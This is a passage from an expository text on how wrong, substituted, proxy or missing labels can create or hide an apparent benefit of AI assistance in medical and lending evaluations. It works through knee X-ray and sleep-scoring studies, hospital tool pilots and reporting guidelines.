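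The formula assumes that marking errors are equally common with and without the AI. Shi and colleagues found an exception in their own data. Each question in one dataset required four true-or-false judgements. Their program rejected answers in an unexpected format, which removed 25.8% of the unassisted answers but only 0.08% of those from the condition with smaller questions, where the interface controlled the format. The unassisted answers were therefore based on fewer votes and were less accurate. This fault accounted for most of the apparent benefit of assistance on that dataset, and they corrected it before publishing.

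### Label errors that the AI repeats

Label errors are much more dangerous if the AI repeats them, as in a case Baltay and colleagues describe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases have wrong labels, and the AI's answer matches the wrong label in all 100. One person answers each case before and after seeing the AI's answer. On 40 of the wrongly labelled cases, the person first answers correctly, then switches to the AI's answer. No other answers change.

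Forty answers changed from right to wrong, which lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points. Scoring against the incorrect labels instead shows a 4-point gain. The reliance measures are reversed too, because they count the 40 switches as appropriate.

More generally, let n be the number of cases. Let g be the net number of answers that move to the label where the label is right, and w the net number that move to it where the label is wrong. Then, with two categories,

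measured gain = (g + w) ÷ n

true gain = (g − w) ÷ n = measured gain − 2w ÷ n

Each answer that changes from the truth to a wrong label makes the measured score two points too high, because it adds one point when it should subtract one.

### How many wrong labels would erase a benefit

This formula gives a simple check on any reported gain. The true gain is zero when w is half the net number of answers that moved to the label. Suppose the labels for the doctor's 400 nodules came from a panel and might be wrong.

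1. Count the answers that changed to match the label and those that changed away from it. Here there are 49 and 31, a net gain of 18 answers, or 4.5 percentage points.
2. Halve the net gain. If 9 of the 49 labels are wrong and the other 31 are right, the doctor really improved 40 answers and spoiled 40, so the benefit is zero.
3. Compare this number with what we know about the labels. Nine is only 2.25% of the 400 labels, so a dataset with labels that are almost 98% accurate could still produce the whole gain. But it is 18% of the 49 labels that matter, so the errors would have to be concentrated there. This is unlikely if they are random, but quite possible if the AI repeats them.

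McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, gives p = 0.04 for 49 improvements and 31 losses. If just one of the 49 labels is wrong, the counts become 48 and 32 and p rises to 0.07, which makes the result inconclusive.

A rough version of the check is possible even when a study reports only average accuracies. With one answer per case, the smallest number of wrong labels that could erase the gain is half the gain multiplied by the number of cases. In Shi and colleagues' condition with smaller questions, the gain of 2 percentage points over 3,957 questions amounts to about 79 answers, so 40 wrong labels could be enough. Their standard for label accuracy would allow nearly 400. If people moved to the AI's answer on only 40% of the wrongly labelled cases, as in the example with 1,000 cases, it would take about 100 wrong labels to erase the gain.

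To rule this out, researchers need a biopsy or another independent check for only the 80 nodules on which the doctor's answer changed. When the doctor gives the same answer with and without the AI, the nodule's label affects both accuracies equally, so it has no effect on the gain.

The team's gain over the AI alone is measured on a different set, the 20 nodules on which the doctor's final answer differs from the AI's. According to the labels, the doctor is right about 13 and the AI about 7, so if three of those 13 labels were wrong, the team would have no advantage. Labels that share the AI's errors understate this gain because they count against a doctor who correctly overrules the AI, while labels that share the doctor's errors, such as those from a panel with the same training, overstate it.

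## Team evaluations when the labels are wrong, substituted or missing

The arithmetic in the previous section shows that a few wrong labels can create or hide a benefit of AI assistance. In two recent studies, researchers marked the same answers against two reference standards, which can show whether this happens in practice. One study involved students who read knee X-rays, and the other involved professionals who scored sleep recordings. In both, the benefit was clearest when the answers were marked against labels from the AI's training source.

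### Knee X-rays marked twice

In Baltay and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, 51 students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI and once without. The sessions were 28 days apart and in random order. Another 17 students missed the second session and dropped out. In the AI session, students recorded a first answer before they saw the AI's.

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Grade 1 is doubtful, and grades 2 and above count as disease. In the public dataset that supplied the images, 25 of the knees were labeled grade 0 and 25 were labeled grade 2 or higher. The AI was trained on other images from the same dataset.

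Baltay and colleagues then asked a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade the images again, without seeing the original labels or anyone else's answers. After discussing their disagreements, the three gave 23 of the 50 images a grade of 1. They also relabeled five of the other 27 from healthy to diseased. Baltay and colleagues left the grade 1 images out of the main analysis because those images had no clear right answer.

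| Labels | Images | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 1.23 (1.08–1.40) | 0.002 |
| Panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 0.178 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer with and without the AI, so 1 means no effect. The two odds ratios in the table are close, and the second comes from about half as many images, so the table doesn't show that the benefit vanished. Two other tests on the 27 images found a small, statistically significant gain (p = 0.037 and p = 0.046). None of these tests accounts for the chance that a different 27 images would have given a different result.

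The students' first answers show where the benefit came from. The next table counts the answers that changed after students saw the AI's output.

| Images | Labels | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 that the panel graded 1 | Original | 116 | 26 | 7.7 points |
| Other 27 | Original | 68 | 33 | 2.5 points |
| Other 27 | Panel | 61 | 40 | 1.5 points |

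The gain over all 50 images was 4.9 points under the original labels. Leaving out the 23 doubtful images cut it to 2.5, and then changing five labels cut it to 1.5. Most of the drop therefore came from leaving out the doubtful images. Even under the original labels, the benefit on the 27 clear images was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.087).

A better test keeps all 50 images and changes only their labels. The odds ratio is 1.02 (p = 0.84) if grade 1 counts as healthy and 1.11 (p = 0.27) if it counts as diseased. The students' improvement was clear only under the dataset's own division of the borderline knees into healthy and diseased.

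The choice of labels also changed the conclusions about reliance. Under the original labels, students accepted wrong advice in 15.6% of all AI-assisted answers. Under the panel's labels for the 27 clear images, they did so in 7.8%, and all of these mistakes were missed disease. But the types of mistake depend on how the grade 1 images are treated. Counting them as healthy makes 247 of the 354 mistakes false alarms, while counting them as diseased makes all 533 mistakes missed disease. A hospital that wanted to train people against the more common mistake would focus on false alarms in the first case and missed disease in the second.

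More extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the original labels but slightly more accurate against the panel's, though that slight advantage could be due to chance. Baltay and colleagues treat this as a warning about small studies and draw no conclusion about extraverts.

They also admit that they can't tell which set of labels is more accurate. The three readers agreed only slightly better than chance on the five grades, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The readers also gave higher grades on average than the dataset did, so they may have had a lower threshold for calling something disease. Settling the question would require evidence other than the X-rays.

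### Sleep recordings marked twice

The sleep study gives stronger evidence that the choice of labels can decide the result. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional sleep scorers with at least four years of experience to mark arousals. These are brief disruptions of sleep that show up in the brain's electrical activity, and doctors use the number per hour to help diagnose sleep disorders.

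Each scorer marked about three hours of sleep from each of two patients, then revised the marks after seeing the AI's suggestions. Kraft and colleagues compared the marks with two standards:

- The training standard came from the clinic whose recordings the AI had learned from. One expert had scored each recording during routine care.
- The consensus combined the eight participants' unaided marks with the clinic's. An algorithm grouped marks that were close in time and gave more weight to scorers it estimated to be reliable, much like the method for estimating annotators' error rates described earlier.

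They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of a scorer's marks that match a recorded arousal) with recall (the share of recorded arousals that the scorer marked). An F1 of 1 is perfect. The table shows the eight scorers' averages before and after they saw the suggestions.

| | Training standard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Arousals in the standard | 160 | 76 |
| Correct marks | 58 → 88 | 51 → 64 |
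| False marks | 50 → 66 | 56 → 90 |
| F1 of the scorers | 0.42 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| F1 of the AI alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |

Scorers added many marks after they saw the AI's suggestions. Most of the extra marks were correct according to the clinic's expert, who had recorded more than twice as many arousals as the consensus contained, but most were false according to the consensus.

The two results clearly differ, unlike those in the knee study. The 95% interval for the gain in F1 was 0.075 to 0.20 against the training standard and −0.030 to 0.037 against the consensus.

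After reviewing the AI's suggestions, one scorer missed only 1 of the 76 consensus arousals, down from 20, but made 236 false marks, up from 156. The scorer's F1 stayed at 0.39 against the consensus but rose from 0.44 to 0.56 against the training standard. The scorer thought the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly.

Nobody in the study reviewed their marks a second time without the AI, so some of the changes could have come from taking another look. The developers had also tuned the AI to miss as few arousals as possible, and it suggested 210, more than either standard contained, so scorers may have learned to mark more arousals in general rather than the ones the clinic's experts would mark. The consensus was also not independent of the scorers who were measured against it.

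### Standards that contain the answers they judge

A reference standard favours anyone whose answers helped to create it. Suppose that two radiologists and an AI each classify nodules correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, and that researchers use their majority vote as the label. The AI disagrees with the label only when both radiologists vote against it. This happens when both radiologists are right and the AI is wrong (0.64 × 0.2 = 12.8% of nodules) or when both are wrong and the AI is right (0.04 × 0.8 = 3.2%). The AI's measured accuracy is therefore 84%, not 80%.

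Now suppose that a doctor who had no vote is also right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority vote is correct for 89.6% of nodules, so the doctor matches it for

0.896 × 0.8 + 0.104 × 0.2 = 73.8%

The doctor and the AI are equally accurate, but the AI appears 10 points better because its votes helped set the labels. If the doctor copied all of the AI's answers, an evaluation would report a gain of 10 points when the true gain is zero. The same problem can arise, but is harder to notice, if the radiologists see the AI's answers before they vote.

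In the sleep study, the bias ran partly the other way. The consensus included the scorers' unaided marks, which probably made their unaided performance look better and the AI's benefit look smaller. It also included the clinic's marks, which may have favoured the AI a little. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that using the participants' own marks could have introduced bias and recommend an independent panel.

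A check that takes fewer resources is to grade each scorer against a consensus of the others. If the AI's output is part of the standard, researchers can remove it and recalculate the results.

### Learning the AI's conventions

Both studies are consistent with the same explanation. An AI can repeat the errors in its labels, but it also learns the annotators' threshold for diagnosing disease. People who follow its advice move towards that threshold. If researchers then score them against labels from the same source, the shift counts as an improvement, whether or not the threshold was right.

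The sleep scorers moved towards the training standard rather than the consensus. The evidence from the knee study is more mixed. Baltay and colleagues found that the AI was not especially likely to repeat the labels that the panel disputed. It agreed with the original label on 17 of the 28 disputed images (61%) and on 18 of the other 22 (82%). However, they had chosen the images so that the AI made a fixed number of mistakes of each kind, so this result doesn't show how it would behave on an ordinary set.

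The explanation also doesn't require the AI to repeat many errors. The AI agreed with the original label on 15 of the 23 images the panel graded 1, which was enough for students who followed it to gain points on images that the panel thought had no clear answer.

Moving towards a convention can be useful. Sleep scorers disagree a great deal, and the participants' F1 scores against the training standard varied less when they had the AI's help. A patient might reasonably want the same diagnosis from any scorer in a clinic, so if the clinic has chosen a standard, helping its staff follow it is a benefit. But researchers shouldn't report this gain in consistency as better detection of disease without further evidence.

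Neither study ran a direct test, which would involve training two AIs on the same recordings, each with labels from a different group of experts, and randomly assigning each scorer to one of the AIs. If each group of scorers moved towards its own AI's standard, the labels would be responsible.

### Five tools in one hospital

Hospitals that want to buy an AI tool also have to decide which labels to trust. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large US hospital while its managers, most of them practising radiologists, evaluated five AI tools. The researchers observed 31 meetings and interviewed managers during the evaluations.

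All five tools had impressive published results but disappointed the managers in the hospital's own pilot tests. The table shows the labels used for each result. The reported figures are AUROCs or similar measures on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tool | Reported figure | Labels behind the reported figure | Labels in the hospital's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79–0.91 | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a specialist | Outlines by one senior specialist |
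| Estimating bone age | 0.989 | Average of three children's radiologists | Average of two children's radiologists |
| Finding urgent chest X-rays | 0.85–0.97 | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Agreement between two senior radiologists |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |
| Breast cancer on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy or a diagnosis after one year | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |

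The pilots don't prove that the published results were wrong. The developers of the two breast cancer tools had used better evidence than the hospital did. A tool that correctly predicted biopsy results would be marked wrong whenever the hospital's radiologist was mistaken. One manager complained that the results included many errors by the mammogram tool and many by the radiologist. Lebovitz and colleagues don't give the pilots' accuracy figures, so we can't tell how far the tools fell short of expectations.

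While looking for faults in the tools, the managers came to doubt the labels. When they examined one of their own outlines of a brain tumour, they disagreed about where the edges should be, and the field had several accepted ways to draw them. The manager testing the bone age tool realised she didn't know how often she and her colleagues would agree with each other, or with themselves on another day.

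They also found that the radiologists who labelled the mammograms hadn't looked at patients' earlier scans, because the developers wanted a fair comparison with an AI that saw only the current image. In normal practice, a radiologist who ignored earlier scans would be guilty of malpractice, so an AI that beats radiologists under these conditions may not beat them at their actual job.

Sometimes a label was a decision about what the hospital wanted. In the chest X-ray pilot, managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients the tool would move to the front of the queue.

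The hospital continued with the three tools whose labels were based only on expert opinion. The managers thought their existing method of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would be better. They could tolerate mistakes from the chest X-ray tool as long as it didn't miss urgent cases, because a radiologist would still read every scan. For the breast cancer tools, they couldn't identify a benefit that would justify the risk of new errors. These decisions were reasonable, but they depended more on the consequences of mistakes than on measured accuracy.

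The hospital could have obtained better breast cancer labels by waiting for biopsies and longer follow-up, but there was little further evidence to wait for on bone age and tumour outlines. For labels like these, researchers can at least have several experts label the same images and report how often they agree. If two experts match each other on 80% of images, a tool that matches one of them on 80% has done as well as another expert would.

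### Labels that stand in for something else

A label can be recorded accurately and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital offers extra care to the patients with the greatest medical need. Nobody can observe need directly, so the developers train a model to predict each patient's future medical costs. Cost is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for need.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use a causal diagram to show how a proxy can mislead. A causal diagram is a drawing in which arrows connect each cause to its effects. In this example it has five parts:

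- X is what the model can see, such as medical records.
- Z is what only the doctor knows, such as how frail the patient looked.
- D is the decision to offer extra care or not.
- Y* is the patient's actual need.
- Y is the recorded cost.

Arrows run from X and Z to D, because doctors use both kinds of information. Arrows also run from D to Y* and Y, because extra care can improve a patient's health and it raises the bill. Guerdan and colleagues identify five problems from this diagram.

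1. Measurement error is the difference between Y and Y*. A very ill patient who lives far from a hospital may cost little. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier research that traced racial disparities in access to care to a poor choice of label.
2. Intervention effects arise because D changes the outcome. A patient who received extra care and stayed well may have needed it badly, but a model trained on the outcome could learn that such patients are low-risk.
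3. Selective labels arise because we see only the outcome of the decision that doctors made. We never find out how the same patient would have done otherwise.
4. Selection bias arises because doctors didn't choose patients at random. Some kinds of patient will be rare among those who received extra care, so the model learns little about how they respond.
5. Confounding arises when Z affects both the decision and the outcome. If doctors gave extra care to patients who looked frail, those patients might do worse than others with the same records, and the care would appear harmful.

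When the decision can't change the outcome, measurement error is the only one of the five problems that applies. The two re-marking studies avoided the other four because a student's answer about a knee doesn't change the knee.

Proxy labels distort measures of reliance as well as accuracy. A doctor who goes against the model's advice and offers extra care to a sick patient whose care costs little makes the right decision, but an evaluation that uses cost as the label would record it as under-reliance.

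Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found that 66 treated the proxy as the target, gave people and the AI the same information, and assumed that decisions don't affect outcomes. These assumptions are reasonable for some experiments, such as one that asked people to estimate the number of jellybeans in a picture, but we can't assume that its results would apply to a hospital or a court.

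No test on the existing data can prove that a proxy is good, because nobody has recorded Y*. Researchers can still test the model against other proxies, such as emergency visits or the number of active illnesses. If assistance improves decisions as measured by cost but not by any of the other proxies, the benefit probably concerns cost alone. Researchers can also calculate how large the measurement error would have to be to reverse the conclusion.

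In a simpler check, which Guerdan and colleagues call the Oracle Test, evaluators imagine that the model predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what would still worry them. A model that predicted medical costs perfectly would still give low priority to ill people who can't get treatment, so predicting costs more accurately can't solve this problem.

### Outcomes that are missing for some cases

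A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so their labels are missing even if repayment is exactly what the bank cares about.

This can make the benefit of AI assistance impossible to determine. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 applications that its staff decided without an AI. Researchers ask the staff to decide them again with an AI's help, and 100 decisions change.

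- The staff now refuse 40 people who originally received loans. Of these, 25 had defaulted and 15 had repaid, for a net gain of 10 correct decisions.
- They now approve 60 people whom the bank originally refused. Nobody knows how many of these would have repaid.

The AI produced a net gain of 70 correct decisions if all 60 would have repaid, and a net loss of 50 if none would have. Its true effect on accuracy is therefore between a loss of 5 percentage points and a gain of 7. An evaluation that left out everyone without a label would show only the gain of 10 decisions.

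These bounds require no assumptions about the missing outcomes. To conclude that the AI helped, we would need to believe that more than 25 of the 60 (about 42%) would have repaid. Even if 90% of the bank's borrowers usually repay, that rate may not apply to these 60, because the bank presumably had reasons to refuse them.

To narrow the bounds, the bank could lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse, which is expensive but gives real outcomes. It could also compare strict and lenient staff, if they receive similar applications, because the lenient ones approve people whom the strict ones would refuse. The cheapest method is to assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with similar records. This fails if staff noticed something that isn't in the records, such as an evasive answer in an interview.

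Lending to a random sample is at least possible. In medicine, the equivalent experiment can be unethical.

### Patients whose recovery nobody can know

Many people whose hearts are restarted after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If doctors believe a patient won't wake up, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, so nobody can find out whether the doctors were right.

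Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 such patients from a US hospital. The outcome was known for only 1,026 of them. The other 1,650, or 61.7%, died after doctors withdrew life support. Anywhere from none to all of those 1,650 could have recovered, so the known outcomes only narrow the share of all patients who could have recovered to a range 61.7 percentage points wide.

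A developer who wants to predict recovery has to decide how to handle these 1,650 patients. One option is to leave them out, but the remaining patients are not typical. Another, common in medical research, is to assume that every decision to withdraw life support was correct and label all of them "would not have recovered". This can produce a self-fulfilling prophecy. If doctors have been too pessimistic about some kind of patient, the model will also underestimate such patients' chances of recovery, and its predictions will encourage doctors to withdraw life support from more of them. A third option is to ask experts what would have happened. Schoeffer and colleagues had assessments from an international panel of 38 specialists, but different ways of combining their opinions give different labels.

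Schoeffer and colleagues use the term label indeterminacy for cases like this, where some labels are unknowable and there is no principled way to choose among the methods for filling them in. They trained models with ten such methods, and the models performed similarly on patients whose outcomes were known. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance of more than 10%. A family might well decide differently depending on which model the hospital used.

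The 19.6% figure compares the most extreme predictions from ten models, so one or two unusual methods could account for much of it, and adding more methods could only raise it. The disagreement is still a serious problem because the usual tests wouldn't show which model to distrust.

Missing outcomes cause the same problem for calibration. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 5% chance of recovery. We can check this score only for those who stayed on life support, and doctors didn't choose them at random. The score could be accurate for these patients and far too low for the ones whose treatment stopped, or the other way round.

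Waiting for more data from the same hospital doesn't help, because doctors will continue to withdraw life support from patients they consider hopeless. Asking more experts gives a better estimate of expert opinion, which may differ from the truth. Researchers can train the model under every plausible method and show how much the prediction for each patient varies. If all ten models give a patient almost no chance, the choice of method matters little for that patient. If they disagree, a doctor who sees only a single confidence score won't know this. Schoeffer and colleagues would prefer designs that predict something else that is knowable and still useful for the decision.

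### When experts score no better than guessing

Uncertain labels can also make skill disappear from the results. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that the recorded label is the answer of one randomly chosen expert. If a share p of experts would choose the more popular answer, another expert matches the label with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

because both must choose the popular answer or both the other one. Someone who tosses a coin matches it half the time.

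| Experts who choose the popular answer | Accuracy of another expert | Accuracy of a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

When experts split evenly on a question, an expert scores no better than a coin flip. If half of a test consists of such questions and 95% of experts give the same answer to each of the others, an expert gets about 70% overall. The highest average score anyone could expect is 72.5%, which an AI could reach by always giving the popular answer. Researchers who overlook this limit could easily conclude that the experts were mediocre and that an AI with a score of 72% had surpassed them.

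On the evenly split questions, the experts may have no skill, or half of them may be highly skilled and the other half consistently wrong. Neither the table nor the labels show which is true, but a biopsy could, if the question has a true answer.

Researchers should therefore report results separately for cases where the annotators agreed and cases where they disagreed, much as the knee study did for its doubtful images.

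### What researchers have to report

The main reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic AI is STARD-AI, published in 2025. It extends STARD, a 2015 checklist for studies of diagnostic tests in general. Several items on the original checklist concern the reference standard. Researchers have to

- describe it in enough detail for others to repeat it, and explain why they chose it if there were alternatives;
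- state whether the people who applied it knew the result of the test under evaluation;
- explain how they handled indeterminate and missing results;
- report how much time passed between the test and the reference standard, and any treatment that patients received in between.

These items would expose many of the problems above. The second would show whether a panel saw the AI's answers before it voted. The third would require a lender or hospital to account for the cases without outcomes in its evaluation. The fourth matters whenever treatment can change the result.

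But under a guideline of this kind, researchers only have to describe their labels, so a study could comply with all four items and still mark everyone against a single radiologist's opinion. None of the items requires a second reference standard or a calculation of how many wrong labels would erase the result. They also concern the accuracy of a test, whereas researchers evaluating AI assistance have to explain how the labels could affect the comparison between people with and without the AI.

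Baltay and colleagues recommend that studies of AI assistance also report how often the annotators agreed, in which direction the labels tend to be wrong, and what happened to ambiguous cases. They would separate over-reliance that leads to missed disease from over-reliance that leads to false alarms. The sleep study suggests also reporting whether the labels used to score people come from the same source as the labels used to train the AI.

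The most useful step may be to publish the individual answers. Baltay and colleagues provide a table listing, for each image, both sets of labels, the AI's prediction and how often students agreed with it. Anyone who later obtains better evidence about those 50 knees can use the table to check which conclusions still hold without repeating the experiment.
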